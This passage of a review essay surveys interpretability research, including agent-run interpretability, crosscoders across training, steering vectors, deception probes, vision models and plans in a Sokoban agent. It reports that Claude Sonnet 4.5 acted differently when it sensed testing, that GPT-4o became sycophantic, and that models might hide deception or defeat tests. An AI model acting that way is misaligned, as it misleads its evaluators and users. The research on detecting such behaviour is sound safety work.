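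The tools influenced the agent, but they misled it or left out what mattered often enough to cancel the gains. Their output usually mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but rarely that one caused the other, so knowing what a model represents was not enough to predict what it would do. The tool that wrote descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

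Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and other interventions from their test, because an agent that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't cover the kind of evidence that made the Dallas example convincing. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests with implanted behaviours, though, so success in those tests may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Barez and colleagues cite the result and regard making internal tools useful to agents as an open challenge.

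Agents can also work on the methods themselves. *Pando* (2026) describes a research agent that spent about 25.5 hours and $600 testing 78 versions of an interpretability agent. Accuracy rose from 80.7% with an existing method to 82.7% on the task used for development, and from 79.2% to 80.6% on other tasks. These differences are mostly within the margin of error, but a score for identifying the relevant inputs improved more clearly, by three to five points. The gains, made with the models of early 2026, were far from the runaway improvement that the review's first caution describes.

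Barez and colleagues are more concerned about errors that spread unnoticed. A model that writes millions of explanations can repeat the same mistake in all of them. If developers then use those explanations to improve the models that write the next ones, the mistake may become more entrenched. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random sample, such as 5%, without knowing which explanations have passed other checks.

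### How complete does an explanation need to be?

Bereska and Gavves want thorough reverse engineering because they hope to show that a model will not behave dangerously. According to a summary by Barez and colleagues, Neel Nanda and his colleagues argued in 2025 for a more pragmatic approach. They said researchers should choose tasks that resemble the problems of future AI systems, measure progress on them, and use whatever method works, even if it doesn't involve the model's internals. The best argument for this approach is that partial understanding can already be useful, and researchers can soon tell whether it is by measuring progress on a task.

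Their example is Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested, which made its safety results hard to interpret. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with awareness of being tested, and used it to suppress that awareness and evaluate the model's behaviour without it. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test. But the method requires someone to decide in advance which property to look for, and the reliability of the evaluation depends on how well the suppression works.

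Defenders of the ambitious aim, such as Gao (2025), reply that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden danger. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no sign of deception, though it could be in the other 70%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that finding no problem with circuit tracing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. They also argue that finding the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it, so researchers need tools that can reveal mechanisms nobody expected. Gao accepts that current tools are far from adequate and proposes starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve.

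Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan for AI models, which would detect most kinds of problem without necessarily explaining every computation. In 2025 he expected this within five to ten years but feared that very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Results from *AuditBench* and from Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools they tested were still well short of this goal in 2026.

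In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) wrote that he could not yet point to a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing circuits. Potts still defends the search for deep theories, comparing AI research without them to epidemiology without genetics.

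Which side is right depends on whether developers will ever need to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. If behavioural tests and partial monitoring remain reliable, the pragmatic approach is the better use of limited resources. If models learn to defeat those tests, developers will need much broader coverage, which the group-operation networks suggest is hard to achieve. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

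## Beyond finished language models: training, vision and reinforcement learning

Most of the work described so far examines language models after training. Bereska and Gavves's fourth request is to extend the field to the training process, top-down analysis, models that handle images, and reinforcement learning.

The most advanced systems of 2024 had learned mainly by predicting text, and Bereska and Gavves noted that researchers considered such systems relatively safe. They stressed reinforcement learning because they thought the next paradigm might differ, in which case progress on interpreting reinforcement learning could prove critical. The change came quickly with DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025 that acquired its ability to reason mainly through reinforcement learning.

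### Features and circuits during training

Researchers can train a separate sparse autoencoder on every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. But then they can't easily tell which item in one dictionary matches which item in the next. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this problem with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. They applied it to 32 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. For each input *x*, the crosscoder computes a single list of coefficients *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* from all the checkpoints together, then rebuilds the activations of each checkpoint *t* with that checkpoint's own directions:

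*a′<sub>t</sub>(x) = Σ f<sub>i</sub>(x)d<sub>i,t</sub> + b<sub>t</sub>*.

If feature *i* does not yet exist at checkpoint *t*, the sparsity penalty shrinks *d<sub>i,t</sub>* towards zero. The length of *d<sub>i,t</sub>* therefore shows how strongly the model represents the feature at checkpoint *t*.

Some features were present in the random weights of the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The model's error fell fast before then, mainly because the model was learning how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow which. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was modest (0.31 in a sample of 100).

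Ge and colleagues also tested how features affect a model's behaviour. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to ignore the singular "desk". During training, features for plural nouns appeared before features that recognise the end of a phrase like "near the desk". On this and two other simple tasks, removing a few tens of the crosscoder's 98,304 features disrupted performance, while keeping only a few tens was enough to recover it.

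All of this describes training that has already taken place. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to know in advance when a circuit would form. An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" has occurred earlier in a text, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". The researchers varied the number of passages a model reads before each update of its weights (*B*) and the length of each passage in tokens (*C*). They found that induction heads form after about

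*U = e<sup>13.26</sup> / (B<sup>0.37</sup>C<sup>0.62</sup>)*

updates. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives roughly 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of passages brings the heads forward to about update 2,200, but by then the model has read 71 million tokens.

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because both numbers contain the product of *B* and *C*, which varied enormously between runs. Even so, it is impressive that two settings chosen before training are enough to predict when a circuit will form.

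But the date depends on what researchers measure. Each update to Pythia used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so by the formula its induction heads should form at about step 390. Ge and colleagues found that features for the same kind of repetition mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two results needn't conflict, because a head is a component of the model and a feature is something the model represents in one layer. But neither result shows when Pythia "learned" to continue repetitions.

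Dating a capability from a model's answers can also mislead, because the model has to learn its readout, the last step, in which a table of weights turns the final activations into a score for each possible token. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave a Pythia model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and saved its final activations at step 1,000 of training. These activations favoured "is" when passed through the readout from that step, but "are" when passed through the readout from the end of training. A simple classifier could tell singular from plural subjects in the activations before the model's answers showed the difference.

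He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap sooner and hardly affected the final error. They trained each model only once, but the result suggests that behavioural tests early in training can make a capability seem to form later than it does. That matters to a developer who wants to catch an unwanted capability as it forms.

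Bereska and Gavves hoped that studying abrupt changes during training would help with reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is rewarded. These three studies concern grammar, copying and similarly simple tasks. They describe ways to watch for abrupt changes, but none of them tests these methods on reward hacking.

### Directions for traits

Top-down analysis starts with a trait, such as formality or dishonesty, and looks for its trace in the activations without first identifying neurons or circuits. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used a common recipe. They asked a model the same questions with instructions to show a trait and with instructions to avoid it. They then averaged one layer's activations over each set of answers and subtracted:

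*v = h̄<sub>with</sub> − h̄<sub>without</sub>*.

Suppose the average activations in a two-neuron layer are (0.8, 0.3) for formal answers and (0.2, 0.1) for other answers to the same questions. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction for formality, *v* = (0.6, 0.2). The content of the questions should largely cancel out because both sets share it. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations as it writes, and detect formality by measuring how far new activations extend along *v*.

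The method needs so few resources that researchers can use it to compare many models. Bereska and Gavves had hoped such comparisons would amount to a "comparative anatomy". Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* (2026) is a step towards this. It maps the characters that several open models can adopt and finds one direction that it associates with behaving like a helpful, professional assistant.

A direction that works on the data used to find it may fail elsewhere. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for deception in a Llama model with eight billion weights. Each training example began with an instruction that the assistant was either honest or deceptive, followed by a true statement with its last five words removed, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The assistant could therefore still finish the statement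 truthfully or falsely. The researchers used only activations from the unfinished statement, which was identical in both versions.

They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Three of their five detectors reached 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind. The best score was 0.992 on a second set, where again the honest and deceptive examples differed only in their instructions. On a set of role-playing scenarios, where the answers also differed, the best detector reached only 0.706. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize something closer to instructions to deceive than to deception in general.

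Model size may be part of the explanation, since researchers at Apollo had reached 0.964 on the same scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model. The choice of directions may also matter. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that detectors transfer better between datasets when researchers first reduce the activations to a few directions that distinguish characters.

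The steering results were less convincing than the detection results. Bajwa and Poesio steered the model while it read role-playing transcripts in which the assistant answered honestly, then asked it whether the assistant had been deceptive. At the strongest setting, its answers moved about 35% of the way towards those it gave for deceptive transcripts. Steering had less effect on whether the model itself deceived. When it wrote its own replies under steering, another language model's ratings of their deceptiveness moved by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, and strong steering made the text much less coherent.

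These experiments only tried to induce deception in honest settings. A developer would usually want to suppress a trait, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and suppressing a trait could work better or worse than inducing one. Directions for harmless traits have similar problems. Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 writing styles and found that many directions weakened when the model wrote summaries or emails instead of answering short questions, while others, such as the one for tweets, became stronger. Users therefore need to test a direction on their intended task.

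### Image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An extra token gathers information about the whole image, and a final layer uses it to choose a class. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the similarity between the two kinds of model to apply methods from language models to an image classifier.

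Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders in the usual way on the output of the second-to-last layer, but they had to adapt the logit lens. In a language model, the logit lens applies the readout to an earlier layer to show which word the model would choose if it stopped there. An image classifier has no vocabulary, so they applied its final classification layer to the extra token instead.

They used both tools to investigate why further training on blurred images helps. This training raised accuracy on new blurred images from 65% to as much as 75%, but barely helped on images with random noise. The logit lens showed the right class emerging in earlier layers than before. The sparse features seemed to change little. Those active for a sharp image and those active for its blurred copy were about as similar after the training as before.

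Gao and colleagues infer that the improvement may not depend on fundamentally different representations. Their evidence is limited, because two models could show the same resemblance between sharp and blurred images while using different features. Bereska's experiments on image classifiers did find large changes in the number of features, but those networks had trained on deliberate attacks, which are harsher than blur.

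*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends the approach to a wider range of models. It reports meaningful features in image encoders and uses features to steer an image-generating diffusion model. Its experiments on LLaVA 1.5, a model that combines images with text, are exploratory. Bereska and Gavves had hoped for mechanisms in such models comparable to the circuits that researchers had traced in language models. A dictionary of features is a starting point for finding them, but it doesn't show how information from an image leads to a particular word.

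### Plans inside a game-playing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in the wrong corner may make the puzzle impossible, and planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of the game with which to simulate moves. It still played better when it had extra time before moving, which suggested planning but could also have come from elaborate rules of thumb.

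Bush and colleagues would call the agent's behaviour planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either can also take the value "never".

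The network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict each fact from the 32 numbers at one square, the activations *g*. For each of the five possible answers *k* (up, down, left, right or never), the probe has a list of weights *w<sub>k</sub>* and computes the score *w<sub>k</sub> · g*. The probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve a puzzle by itself. It did far better than a similar probe that was given the board instead of the activations, so the information came from the agent's own processing.

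When the researchers plotted the predictions for all the squares together, they saw connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the agent first formed a short route that a wall or box made impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour steadily improved, as expected if the agent was refining a plan.

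To test whether the agent acts on these plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

*g′ = g + w<sub>k</sub>*.

The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

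| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates are well above the control in every layer, though by a smaller margin for boxes in the first layer. Each rate comes from 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the intervention also changed the planned routes, so the added vectors did more than block a path. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time only once the probes could reliably decode its plans.

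This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it rests largely on selected examples of the agent abandoning a bad route. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they left open whether agents learn to plan in more general environments.

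The Sokoban agent is a recurrent network, not a transformer, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Probing the agent and adding directions to its activations worked well, but it helped that the activations form a grid matching the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. In most networks, they would first have to find where such information is.

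### Reinforcement learning in language models

Bush and colleagues see a parallel between how their agent revises its plans and how DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself in its written reasoning. The parallel is only suggestive, because that reasoning is part of the model's output and doesn't show which internal computation produced the correction.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) uses a crosscoder to compare a related model, a Llama model that writes out its reasoning, with the base model it came from. It then steers the resulting features to see whether they affect the reasoning. As the title indicates, the activations just before the word "wait", which such models often write when they begin to reconsider, influence what follows. But the comparison can't separate the effects of rewards from those of imitation, because the Llama model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's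 answers and had no reinforcement learning of its own at that stage.

A more direct test would compare checkpoints of one model before, during and after reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues suggest that their crosscoder method might extend to later stages of training, but they tested it only on pretraining.

Bereska and Gavves also wanted to know how systems represent goals and rewards, whether they develop an internal model of the reward, and whether they acquire subgoals or proxies that their designers did not intend. The Sokoban study comes closest to finding subgoals, since each planned push is a step towards a solved puzzle, but it doesn't identify the agent's ultimate goal. An agent that values having boxes on targets could form the same plans on ordinary boards as one that values some feature that merely accompanies success in training. To tell them apart, researchers would need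 boards on which the two goals require different moves, and would then have to find the representation that determines which moves the agent makes. The distillation study concerns patterns of reasoning and doesn't answer these questions for language models either.
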